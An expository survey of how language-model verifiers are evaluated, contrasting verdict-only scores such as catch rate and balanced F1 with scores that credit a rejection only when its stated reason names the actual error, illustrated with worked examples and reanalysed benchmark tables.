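# Genuine error detection and lucky rejections in the evaluation of language-model verifiers

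## What an LLM verifier does and how its verdicts are scored

A language-model verifier is a large language model (LLM) that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The solution usually comes from another language model, but sometimes from the same one. Developers use verifiers where no mechanical check exists. A short program can compare a final number with an answer key, but it cannot decide whether each step of a proof written in English follows from the earlier ones.

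A verifier may reject a wrong solution because it found the error or because it raised a false objection. Most scoring methods count both as successes, and researchers disagree about whether the difference matters and how to measure it.

### Input and output

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a verifier takes a problem and a candidate solution and returns REJECT or PASS, and it may add reasons. The verdict is the accept-or-reject decision, apart from any reasons. In the paper's experiments, the verifier has no reference solution or formal proof checker, which is also the usual situation in practice.

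Most current verifiers write an analysis before giving a verdict. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, study "generative verifiers", which produce step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and then the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". Other verifiers return a grade. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for mathematical proofs that summarizes the problems it found, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, produce a continuous score. They ask a model for a rating on a 20-level scale, then average the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the most probable one. They did this to reduce ties, since ordinary one-number ratings were equal in 27% of comparisons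 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks.

Running a yes-or-no verifier many times also produces a score, the fraction of runs that end in rejection. A threshold turns any such score back into a verdict. Nie and colleagues point out that moving the threshold only trades one kind of mistake for the other. If more runs must end in rejection before a solution is rejected, the verifier will reject fewer correct solutions but accept more wrong ones.

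### Three uses

The first use is filtering. In rejection sampling, a solver model keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, note that with unlimited attempts the accuracy of this procedure approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct. They subtract the solver's unaided accuracy from that share and call the difference "verifier gain". Zhou and colleagues instead draw a fixed pool of 64 solutions per problem, discard those the verifier rejects, and compare the share of correct solutions before and after.

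Nie and colleagues have human readers in mind. Where experts must check whatever passes, the cost of a poor filter is expert time, and they derive how much. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are correct, the catch rate the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects, and the false-rejection rate the share of correct solutions that it rejects. For each correct solution that survives the filter, experts read on average

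1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − catch rate) / [*p*(1 − false-rejection rate)]

candidates. Suppose one candidate in ten is correct and the verifier rejects 5% of the correct ones. With a catch rate of 60%, experts read about 4.8 candidates per correct solution. At 80% they read 2.9. Without any filter they would read ten. The formula contains nothing about reasons.

Verifiers also supply a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. Where no answer key exists, a verifier's score can serve as the reward, and Shao and colleagues train their proof generator this way. Kwok and colleagues also use their continuous score as a reward. Compared with a reward given only on success, it made learning about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on a set of robotics tasks and about 1.1 times as sample-efficient for a small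 model trained on mathematics problems.

The third use is feedback for repair, where a generator receives the verifier's comments and tries again. For the hardest competition problems, Shao and colleagues keep a pool of candidate proofs that starts at 64, and run the verifier 64 times on each proof. In every round, they pair each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs with eight of its written analyses, preferring those that report a problem, and the generator writes a new proof from each pair. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks. The same system thus uses the verifier's scores for filtering and training, and its comments for repair. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar loop in Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, which cycles between a generator, a verifier and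 a reviser. It also cites an earlier verify-and-refine procedure that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Filtering and the simplest form of training require only the verifier's verdict or score, while repair also requires its written reasons.

### Three rejections of one wrong solution

For example, a price of $50 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The rise adds $10, making the price $60. The fall takes off 20% of $60, which is $12, so the final price is $48. A proposed solution adds $10, subtracts $10, and gets $50. Its error is in the second step, where it subtracts 20% of the original $50 instead of 20% of $60.

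Three verifiers examine this solution, and all three reject it.

- Verifier A gives as its reason that the second 20% is 20% of $60. That is the error, and the rejection is a *genuine detection*: the stated reason identifies something actually wrong in the solution.
- Verifier B objects that 20% of $50 is $12. This is false, and the line it objects to is one of the correct lines in the solution. The rejection is a *lucky catch*: the solution is indeed wrong, but not for the reason given.
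- Verifier C writes only "I get 48". It has solved the problem again and found that the answers differ.

A score based on verdicts gives A, B and C one point out of one each, but their verdicts would differ on other solutions. The correct solution to this problem also begins by adding $10. Neither A's nor C's comment gives a reason to reject it, but B's arithmetic, applied consistently, would reject it too. A reviser could correct the incorrect solution using A's comment. From C's comment, it would learn that the answer is wrong but would have to find the error itself, and B's comment would direct it to a line that is already correct.

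C is harder to classify. Its rejection is not just luck, since a correct recalculation is good evidence that $50 is wrong, but it does not locate the error. Whether it counts as a genuine detection depends on whether the reason for rejecting an answer must identify the error.

### The four outcomes and the usual scores

Set the reasons aside for a moment. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells, which statisticians call a confusion matrix. Suppose a verifier judges 100 solutions, 40 of them correct and 60 wrong, with these results:

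| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution (40) | 36 correct acceptances | 4 false rejections |
| Wrong solution (60) | 15 missed errors | 45 catches, genuine or lucky |

The catch rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and the false-rejection rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

Three further scores depend on which class is treated as "positive". *Precision* is the share of the items the verifier puts in the positive class that belong there. *Recall* is the share of the items belonging to the positive class that the verifier puts there. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which lies nearer to the lower of the two. With correct solutions as the positive class, precision in the example is 36/51 (71%), recall is 36/40 (90%) and F1 is 79%. With incorrect solutions as the positive class, the same 100 verdicts give a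 precision of 45/49 (92%), a recall of 45/60 (75%) and an F1 of 83%.

*Balanced F1* avoids this. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of step-by-step verification on olympiad mathematics, defines it as the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones. In the example those are 90% and 75%, so balanced F1 is 82%. Swapping which class counts as positive doesn't change the result. According to *Hard2Verify*, ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark for finding the first wrong step, reports the same quantity as plain "F1". A score labelled "F1" may therefore be balanced F1 or the ordinary F1 for either class.

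Scores are balanced because a verifier that favors one verdict can do well on cruder measures. If only five solutions in a hundred are correct, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless, and its balanced F1 is zero. Weak verifiers often accept too much instead. On Hard2Verify, the weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. When Pandit and colleagues scored whole solutions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 58.9% accuracy across the two classes, but its balanced F1 was only 33.6%. These figures imply that it was right on about 98% of one class and 20% of the other.

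Verifiers can also be biased toward rejection. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had models check scientific claims against evidence. On claims about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 95% of the unsupported ones but accepted only 53% of the supported ones. They took the Claude models' high catch rates as a sign of broad rejection more than of careful checking. A catch rate is hard to interpret without the false-rejection rate.

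### What "false positive" means

Papers on verifiers differ in which class they treat as positive, so readers can easily take a result to mean its opposite. Nie et al., Zhou et al. and Lu et al. treat a correct solution as the positive case, so a "false positive" is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. Shao et al. use the term the same way when they complain of high false-positive rates in models that declare flawed proofs valid.

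Others treat a verifier as an error detector, so a positive result means that it has reported an error. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of economic theory research with LLM agents, the verifier's "false positives" are unfounded objections, such as complaints about mismatched conventions or demands for needless generality. Its "false negatives" are flaws that the verifier misses, which *Theorist Toolbox* describes as more dangerous. Shao and colleagues are also concerned about missed flaws, but call them false positives.

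| Plain name | If a correct solution is positive | If a rejection is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | True positive | True negative |
| False rejection | False negative | False positive |
| Missed error | False positive | False negative |
| Catch | True negative | True positive |
| Catch rate | True negative rate (TNR) | Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) |

The plain names in the left-hand column mean the same thing under either convention.

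Neither convention has a separate cell for the lucky catch. Verifier B's rejection of the $50 solution goes in the same cell as Verifier A's, so no score computed from the four cells can distinguish them. Balanced F1 offers some indirect protection, because a verifier that raises false objections everywhere will also reject correct solutions, which lowers its score. But rejecting a wrong solution because of a false objection still earns full credit.

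### The verdict-only habit in a benchmark

*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark now mostly of historical interest, shows how this works in practice. It collected about 3,800 model-written answers to questions in mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, code and algorithmic tasks, and tested how well 17 language models could generate, criticize and correct such answers. When criticizing, the models were asked for more than a verdict. One prompt told the model to review the answer and find problems with it, and another required a written analysis alongside the verdict.

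The benchmark scores only a model's verdict, not its analysis. A model earns one point for each answer it calls wrong that is in fact wrong. Precision is the number of points divided by the number of answers the model called wrong, recall is the number of points divided by the number that really were wrong, and the critique score is the F1 of the two. Verifiers A, B and C would each earn the point for the $50 solution. Lin and colleagues chose this scoring deliberately, arguing that finer scoring suits only particular tasks, that reliable human annotation is expensive, and that using GPT-4 as the grader would introduce its own errors.

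The published figures show how poorly such a score can reflect a model's ability to find errors. About 51.6% of the answers in the benchmark are wrong, so a program that called every answer wrong without reading any of them would have a precision of 51.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 68%. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86% and no other model reached 64%. The scores also depended a good deal on how readily a model rejected answers. Vicuna-13b, a small open model, called 22% of the answers wrong and scored 41% when the prompt asked only for a verdict. When the prompt also asked for an analysis, it called under 5% wrong and scored 12%. Those two scores don't show whether its objections were better in the second run than in the first.

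This practice continued after CriticBench. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) run several checks on a proof and reject it if any one of them reports a flaw. They define the catch rate as the proportion of "detected errors" among wrong proofs, but they score only the verdict on the whole proof, so a rejection counts as a detected error whatever the verifier objected to. They read the verifiers' reasons by hand for a sample of false rejections. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller open model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense; for GPT-5, 2 of 20 were, and 9 of the other 18 identified critical errors that the benchmark's human graders had missed. They did not check the reasons for rejecting wrong proofs, on the ground that these rejections are generally correct classifications. This omission matters especially for the weaker model, because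 a verifier that raises baseless objections to correct proofs may well raise them to wrong proofs too, where they count as detected errors.

Some newer benchmarks report both kinds of score. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask models to judge 888 proofs. Experts have annotated each proof in full, marking fatal errors separately from slips that a small correction would fix. The "Rough" score depends only on the verdict, as CriticBench's does. The second score comes from meta-verification, in which another model compares the verifier's stated errors and reasoning with the experts' notes.

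## The case for scoring the verdict alone

When a verifier is used only to filter solutions, nobody reads its reasons, and all that matters is how many of the accepted solutions are correct. Two verifiers that give the same verdicts accept the same solutions, even if one found every error and the other raised only false objections. On this view, a score based on verdicts measures everything a filter does.

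### The share of correct solutions after filtering

The quality of the accepted solutions depends on three numbers: the solver's accuracy *p*, the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability *p*(1 − false-rejection rate). It is both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − catch rate). The share of accepted solutions that are correct is therefore

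*p*(1 − false-rejection rate) / [*p*(1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − *p*)(1 − catch rate)]

This is the reciprocal of the number of accepted solutions that experts read for each correct one, which Nie and colleagues derived. If half of the accepted solutions are correct, that number is two.

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 proofs, 300 of them correct, and three verifiers filter them with the catch rates and false-rejection rates that Kong and colleagues measured on their 888 proofs.

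| Verifier | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 237 | 187 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 234 | 206 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 289 | 435 | 40% |

On Kong and colleagues' second score, which also covers the verifier's reasons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads GPT-5.5 by 0.2 points. GPT-5.5 leads on the score for the verdict alone. Both gaps are small, but a developer who wanted only a filter would ignore the second score and choose GPT-5.5.

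The formula assumes that the solver can keep trying until the verifier accepts something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact result for a fixed number of attempts *N*, when the system submits a random accepted candidate and fails if there is none. If the verifier accepts a candidate with probability *s*, the chance of submitting a correct solution is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. With the GPT-5.5 figures, the chance of submitting a correct solution is 24% for one attempt, 37% for two, 50% for four and 55% for eight, and it never exceeds 56%.

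With a single attempt, the filter lowers the success rate below the 30% the solver would achieve alone. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Filtering one attempt per issue through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

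The two rates also help explain when repeated checks are worthwhile. Iyengar compared one call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls, using only the recorded verdicts of eight language-model judges and not their reasons. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a single call accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. The majority vote accepted slightly more of both, 95.5% and 53.4%, and the system's final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and more correct ones. With 64 candidates per question, it added 4.8 points of accuracy.

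Other work on filtering uses the same two quantities. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) calls the share of correct solutions accepted "completeness" and the catch rate "soundness". Nie and colleagues' goal of "one-sided verification" is to maximize the catch rate while keeping the false-rejection rate under a fixed cap. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adopts the same goal.

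### Rejection sampling, best-of-N and the ROC curve

A verifier that returns a score has a different pair of acceptance rates, one for wrong solutions and one for correct ones, at every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of wrong solutions accepted, *F*, on the horizontal axis and the share of correct solutions accepted, *T*(*F*), on the vertical axis. Strict thresholds lie near the bottom left of the curve, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, and lenient ones lie near the top right.

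*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, proves that this curve and the solver's accuracy on a problem fully determine how well two common procedures do on that problem. One is rejection sampling, whose accuracy is given by the share formula above, evaluated at one point on the curve.

The other procedure is best-of-N, which draws *N* solutions and returns the one with the highest score. It fails when a wrong solution comes top, which means that the other *N* − 1 all score lower. A random candidate scores below the threshold at *F* with probability

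ψ(*F*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *T*(*F*))

Any of the *N* candidates may be the wrong one that comes top, and its score may fall anywhere along the curve. Adding up these possibilities gives

accuracy = 1 − *N*(1 − *p*) ∫₀¹ ψ(*F*)^(*N*−1) d*F*

For a perfect verifier, *T*(*F*) is 1 everywhere, and the expression reduces to 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance that at least one candidate is correct. For two candidates, the improvement over one is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*A* − 1), where *A* is the area under the curve. If the score is unrelated to correctness, *A* is one half and the improvement is zero.

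If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit, which depends on the slope of the curve at the verifier's strictest threshold. If the verifier accepts correct solutions ten times as often as wrong ones at that threshold, a solver with 30% accuracy approaches 81%.

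Results with a few samples don't show this limit, because they depend on the lenient end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally useful as verifiers with few samples but differed in usefulness as the number of samples grew. They also sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few problems, and the formulas closely predicted the accuracy of both procedures.

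One of their results extends the argument to training. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model only for passing the verifier's threshold and penalizes it for moving away from its original behavior. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy produces the same distribution of solutions as rejection sampling. In this idealized case, the verifier's reasons don't affect training either.

### What verifier gain revealed

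Verifier gain for GPT-5.5 in the table above is 26 points, the difference between 56% and 30%. Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts real improvements. They paired 12 solvers with 12 verifiers in every combination and let each solver retry up to ten times. The measured improvement tracked verifier gain more closely with ten attempts than with three, which is expected because verifier gain assumes unlimited attempts.

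They then applied it to 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of other model families. A verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solver's answers were more like its own. The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

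Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong solutions that came from themselves or their own family. Plain accuracy would have hidden part of this pattern. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a verifier by its gain with a particular solver. They found this systematic bias and a practical remedy for it using verdicts alone.

### A planning study with GPT-4

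An older experiment tested directly whether a solver benefits from knowing why its answer was wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, used GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, on four tasks:

- Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that equals 24.
- Graph coloring, where connected points must have different colors.
- Blocksworld, which asks for a plan to rearrange blocks.
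- Mystery Blocksworld, the same planning problem with obscured wording.

GPT-4 proposed a solution and received feedback for up to 15 rounds. In one version, GPT-4 was also the verifier. In others, an external program checked every solution correctly, and its feedback was either only that the answer was wrong, the first error, or a list of every error. In the last version, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question again until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each version.

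| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as verifier | Program: "wrong" only | Program: first error | Program: all errors | No feedback, 15 attempts | No feedback, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | n/a | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

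The external program brought large gains, while GPT-4's own verdicts made three of the four results worse. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the detail of the feedback made very little difference, and that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable verdict. That is true of three tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the result from 60% to 87%, well above the result of even 25 attempts without feedback. With 100 problems per task, that 27-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

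The study therefore supports scoring the verdict alone when the system only filters and resamples. It is weaker evidence that reasons don't matter for repair, since a correct reason helped a good deal on the task GPT-4 was best at. The program gave only true reasons, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of false ones.

### The cost of grading reasons

Verdict labels are easy to produce when an answer key exists. Zhou and colleagues sampled 64 responses from each of 15 models on 4,444 problems, about 4.3 million in total. For mathematics, a program compared final answers with the key, and a language model supplemented it to avoid marking correct answers wrong. Iyengar used published solutions and verdicts, with no new labels, to decide how to divide a computing budget between solving and checking. The method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting.

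Grading a verifier's reasons costs far more than scoring its verdict alone. Kong and colleagues needed experts with PhD-level training to annotate every proof. The model they used for meta-verification, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, but its mistakes still add to those of the verifier and the experts. A 0.2-point difference between two verifiers therefore means little.

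Verdict labels have errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers used in training. On mathematics problems, rule-based programs rejected 7–14% of correct answers on average, and in one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Grading against an answer key also passes solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning.

Scoring the verdict alone saves less work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Someone has to read a proof to label it wrong, and by then the reader has usually found an error. Writing that error down takes extra work, but much less than starting from nothing. The argument that verdict-only scoring saves work is therefore strongest for problems with short answers and weakest for proofs, where developers most need verifiers.

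### Random rejection

Blanket rejection gives a verifier a high catch rate, but it can be detected from the high false-rejection rate. A verifier that rejects 70% of solutions at random catches 70% of the wrong ones and rejects 70% of the correct ones. The 30% acceptance rate then cancels in the share formula and leaves *p*, so the accepted solutions are no more likely to be correct than the original ones. Dorner and colleagues note that the same holds for any verdict independent of correctness.

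Youden's *J* is the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate. It is zero for a verifier that rejects at random, however strict or lenient, because changing how often it rejects moves both rates by the same amount. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses "strictness" for a verifier's overall tendency to accept or reject, which is separate from its ability to tell right from wrong. A guessing correction uses the false-rejection rate to estimate how many catches were lucky.

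GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution in the planning study, whether right or wrong. As a verifier of graph colorings, it rejected 93.5% of the wrong ones and 95.8% of the correct ones, so a coloring that it accepted was slightly less likely to be correct than one picked at random. On Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 395 of 397 wrong plans and 100 of 103 correct plans. Its catch rates look excellent, and its accuracy was still 72% on the colorings and 80% on the plans because most of the solutions were wrong. Stechly and colleagues found many written criticisms of colorings in which GPT-4 referred to connections that did not exist, but a reader can tell that its verdicts were useless by comparing its catch rates with its false-rejection rates, without reading the criticisms.

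This check can fail if the rates are averaged over problems of different difficulty. For example, a verifier might accept all of 100 solutions to easy problems, 90 of them correct, and reject all of 100 solutions to hard problems, 10 of them correct. It would catch 90% of the wrong solutions and reject only 10% of the correct ones, even though it can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one on any single problem.

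Real verifiers show a milder form of this. Iyengar found that the judges' rates on GPQA varied with the difficulty of the question. With 64 candidates, a forecast based on the averaged rates predicted a gain of 10 points from nine judge calls, but the actual gain was 4.8. Measuring the rates separately for each problem removed the error and still required only verdicts.

### Cues that may not last

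The verdict-only view is harder to defend when a verifier relies on a feature that happens to accompany wrong solutions. Length may be one such feature, since *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones for nearly every model tested. Suppose that 70% of a solver's wrong solutions are long, but only 30% of its correct ones. A verifier that rejects every long solution has a catch rate of 70% and a false-rejection rate of 30%. If the solver is right 30% of the time, half of the accepted solutions will be correct, the same share as with a verifier that checked the mathematics and had the same two rates.

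Now the developer trains the solver to write briefly, so that only 20% of its solutions are long, among both the right and the wrong ones. Both of the verifier's rates fall to 20%, and the filter becomes worthless. The original rates could not have distinguished this verifier from one that found errors.

There is some evidence that trained scorers use more than the correctness of a solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied small reward models, which score solutions without writing reasons. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with such a model raised a solver's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they removed the problem statement from the reward model's input, accuracy was still 66.1%, so most of the small gain didn't depend on reading the question. But a scorer can find an algebra mistake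 without the question, and many solutions restate parts of it, so the experiment does not prove that the reward model used an irrelevant cue. It also provides little evidence about current verifiers that reason at length.

Zhou and colleagues found that catch rates fell as solvers became stronger, and Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose catch rate dropped from 68% to 17%. Stronger solvers make subtler errors, which even a verifier that looks for real errors would miss more often, so such a drop doesn't prove that the verifier relies on a false cue. Sometimes the only cause is a badly placed threshold. Iyengar found that 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a larger Llama model more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each solver, only 9 of the 19 did, about as many as chance would give.

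A defender of verdict-only scoring can reply that developers should measure the rates again whenever the solver or the type of problem changes. This works well where an answer key makes new labels easy to get. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates two goals for a verifier. The weaker goal is to work on solutions from the same source as its training examples, and the stricter one is to keep working when the source changes. Developers often need a verifier that meets the stricter goal, because they measure it on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them. To measure the rates again on those problems, people have to judge a new sample of solutions by hand.

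## The case for requiring the right reason

The argument for checking a verifier's reasons is that developers use it on different problems from those they test it on. Rejecting a wrong solution because of a real error is evidence that the verifier can find errors, an ability that should carry over to new solutions. If the error it cites isn't there, the verdict is right by coincidence and is little evidence of how the verifier will judge the next solution. On this view, a rejection should earn credit only if it is based on an actual error.

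Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, makes this argument about models that review Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will flag most of the faulty modules, but often for reasons unrelated to the faults. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both correctly rejected a module with a faulty asynchronous reset, which should return the circuit to its starting state without waiting for the clock. Both objected to a construct that Verilog allows, and neither mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would rewrite a valid line and leave the fault in place.

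Sometimes the reason contradicts the verdict. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a counting problem whose answer is 48. One solution gave 54, and a verifier without special training correctly rejected it. In its comments, however, the verifier raised an objection, partly withdrew it and concluded, "Therefore, the final answer is actually correct." A score based only on verdicts counts this as a success.

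Checking reasons can also show an ability that verdicts alone don't reveal. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) asked six models to review single claims supported by statistics, some of them valid and some impossible. The models criticized every claim, so their catch rate and false-rejection rate were both 100%, and their verdicts were useless for filtering. Pradhan and Goley then counted only the reviews that named the specific flaw. The models named it in 95–100% of reviews when it was an impossibly narrow confidence interval, but in only 0–23% when it was a p-value smaller than the test could produce.

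### Five outcomes instead of four

Liu and colleagues, whose tests on scientific claims were described earlier, turned the argument into a score. In their confusion matrix, a positive means that the verifier reported an error. They split the true positives into two groups, which gives five outcomes instead of the usual four.

| Solution | Verifier | Stated reason | Outcome | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
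| Wrong | Rejects | Identifies the actual error | Genuine detection | True positive |
| Wrong | Rejects | Wrong or unrelated | Lucky catch | False positive |
| Correct | Rejects | Not examined | False rejection | False positive |
| Wrong | Accepts | Not examined | Missed error | False negative |
| Correct | Accepts | Not examined | Correct acceptance | True negative |

Their main measure of the quality of reasons is precision at rejection:

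Prec@Rej = genuine detections / (genuine detections + lucky catches)

Liu and colleagues describe Prec@Rej as a share of rejections, but the formula leaves out rejections of correct solutions and gives the share of *caught wrong solutions* for which the verifier named the error. A verifier could therefore reject every correct solution and still have a Prec@Rej of 100%, so Prec@Rej should be reported with a false-rejection rate, just as a catch rate should.

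The taxonomy does not cover the reasons for accepting a solution, so a verifier that accepts a correct proof without reading it gets the same credit as one that checked every line. The practical excuse is that a rejection usually points to something specific that a judge can check, while an acceptance implies that there is no error anywhere.

The definition of a genuine detection is also strict, since the reason must identify the solver's exact error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applies a similar standard to answers with a planted error. A judge's explanation earns credit only if it names that error, and naming a different one counts as a failure. Under such a rule, Verifier C from the $50 example, which wrote only "I get 48", would probably count as a lucky catch, even though it calculated its answer rather than guessing.

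### GPT-4o-mini checks its own answers

Liu and colleagues applied the score in a small experiment on self-verification. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model now far behind the best ones, wrote one solution to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and to each of 200 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. It then received each problem with its own solution and returned a verdict with its reasoning. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the verdict was right and whether the reasoning behind a rejection identified the source of the error.

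They repeated the check with three prompts, modelled on those in their tests of scientific claims. The baseline prompt asked for a judgement. The other two were based on ideas from database theory. Under the *closed-world assumption*, anything that a database does not record is false, so a flight missing from the timetable does not exist. Under the *open-world assumption*, the timetable may be incomplete. A closed-world verifier accepts a claim only if every part of it has explicit support, while an open-world verifier accepts a claim unless it finds a contradiction. Suppose a solution asserts without proof that a function has only one maximum. A closed-world verifier should reject the solution, but an open-world verifier should accept it unless something contradicts the assertion.

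The published table gives Prec@Rej and four counts for each run, but it merges lucky catches and false rejections into one column of "false positives". The two can be separated using Prec@Rej. For the GPQA baseline, the table reports 19 genuine detections, 43 correct acceptances, 54 missed errors, 82 false positives and a Prec@Rej of 19/75. Of the 75 caught solutions, 19 were genuine detections, so the other 56 were lucky catches. The remaining 26 of the 82 false positives were therefore false rejections. The same calculation works for the other five runs.

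| Problems | Prompt | Genuine detections | Lucky catches | False rejections | Missed errors | Correct acceptances | Prec@Rej |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Baseline | 19 | 56 | 26 | 54 | 43 | 0.253 |
| GPQA | Closed-world | 24 | 64 | 30 | 41 | 39 | 0.273 |
| GPQA | Open-world | 14 | 54 | 27 | 61 | 42 | 0.206 |
| AIME | Baseline | 30 | 87 | 6 | 56 | 21 | 0.256 |
| AIME | Closed-world | 38 | 93 | 8 | 42 | 19 | 0.290 |
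| AIME | Open-world | 24 | 82 | 5 | 67 | 22 | 0.226 |

False rejections and correct acceptances should add up to the number of correct solutions, which the verification prompt cannot change. The recovered counts pass this check, with totals of 69 in all three GPQA runs and 27 in all three AIME runs.

Under every prompt, GPT-4o-mini named the actual error in fewer than 30% of the wrong solutions it rejected. On GPQA with the baseline prompt, 118 of its 198 verdicts were right (59.6%), but the figure falls to 62 (31.3%) if lucky rejections count as failures. On AIME, its accuracy falls from 69.0% to 25.5%. The model was therefore more accurate on AIME than on GPQA when only the verdict counted, but less accurate when the reason also had to be right.

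GPT-4o-mini looked poor even when scored on its verdicts alone. Rejecting every answer unread would have given 65% accuracy on GPQA and 86.5% on AIME, and GPT-4o-mini scored lower on both. But verdict-only scoring couldn't show how rarely it had found the error when it correctly rejected an answer.

### Rejections of correct solutions

One of the two conclusions Liu and colleagues draw from the closed-world runs is that stricter checking made the verifier reject too many correct solutions. As evidence, they cite 94 false positives on GPQA and 101 on AIME. But in most of these cases, the verifier rejected a wrong solution for a bad reason. It rejected a correct solution in only 30 of the 94 GPQA cases and 8 of the 101 AIME cases. It could not have rejected close to 101 correct AIME solutions, because GPT-4o-mini had solved only 27 of the problems.

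The closed-world prompt raised false rejections from the baseline prompt's 26 to 30 on one set and from 6 to 8 on the other. Those increases are too small to show that it causes over-rejection, although the main tests on scientific claims do show a trade-off of this kind. GPT-4o-mini rejected too many correct GPQA answers under every prompt, with a false-rejection rate between 38% and 43%.

The evidence about false rejections on AIME is limited. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini because an accuracy of about 25–35% would supply enough correct and incorrect solutions. Based on the recovered counts, its accuracy was 35% on GPQA but only 13.5% on AIME. AIME therefore had only 27 correct solutions, so changing one verdict moves the false-rejection rate by almost four percentage points.

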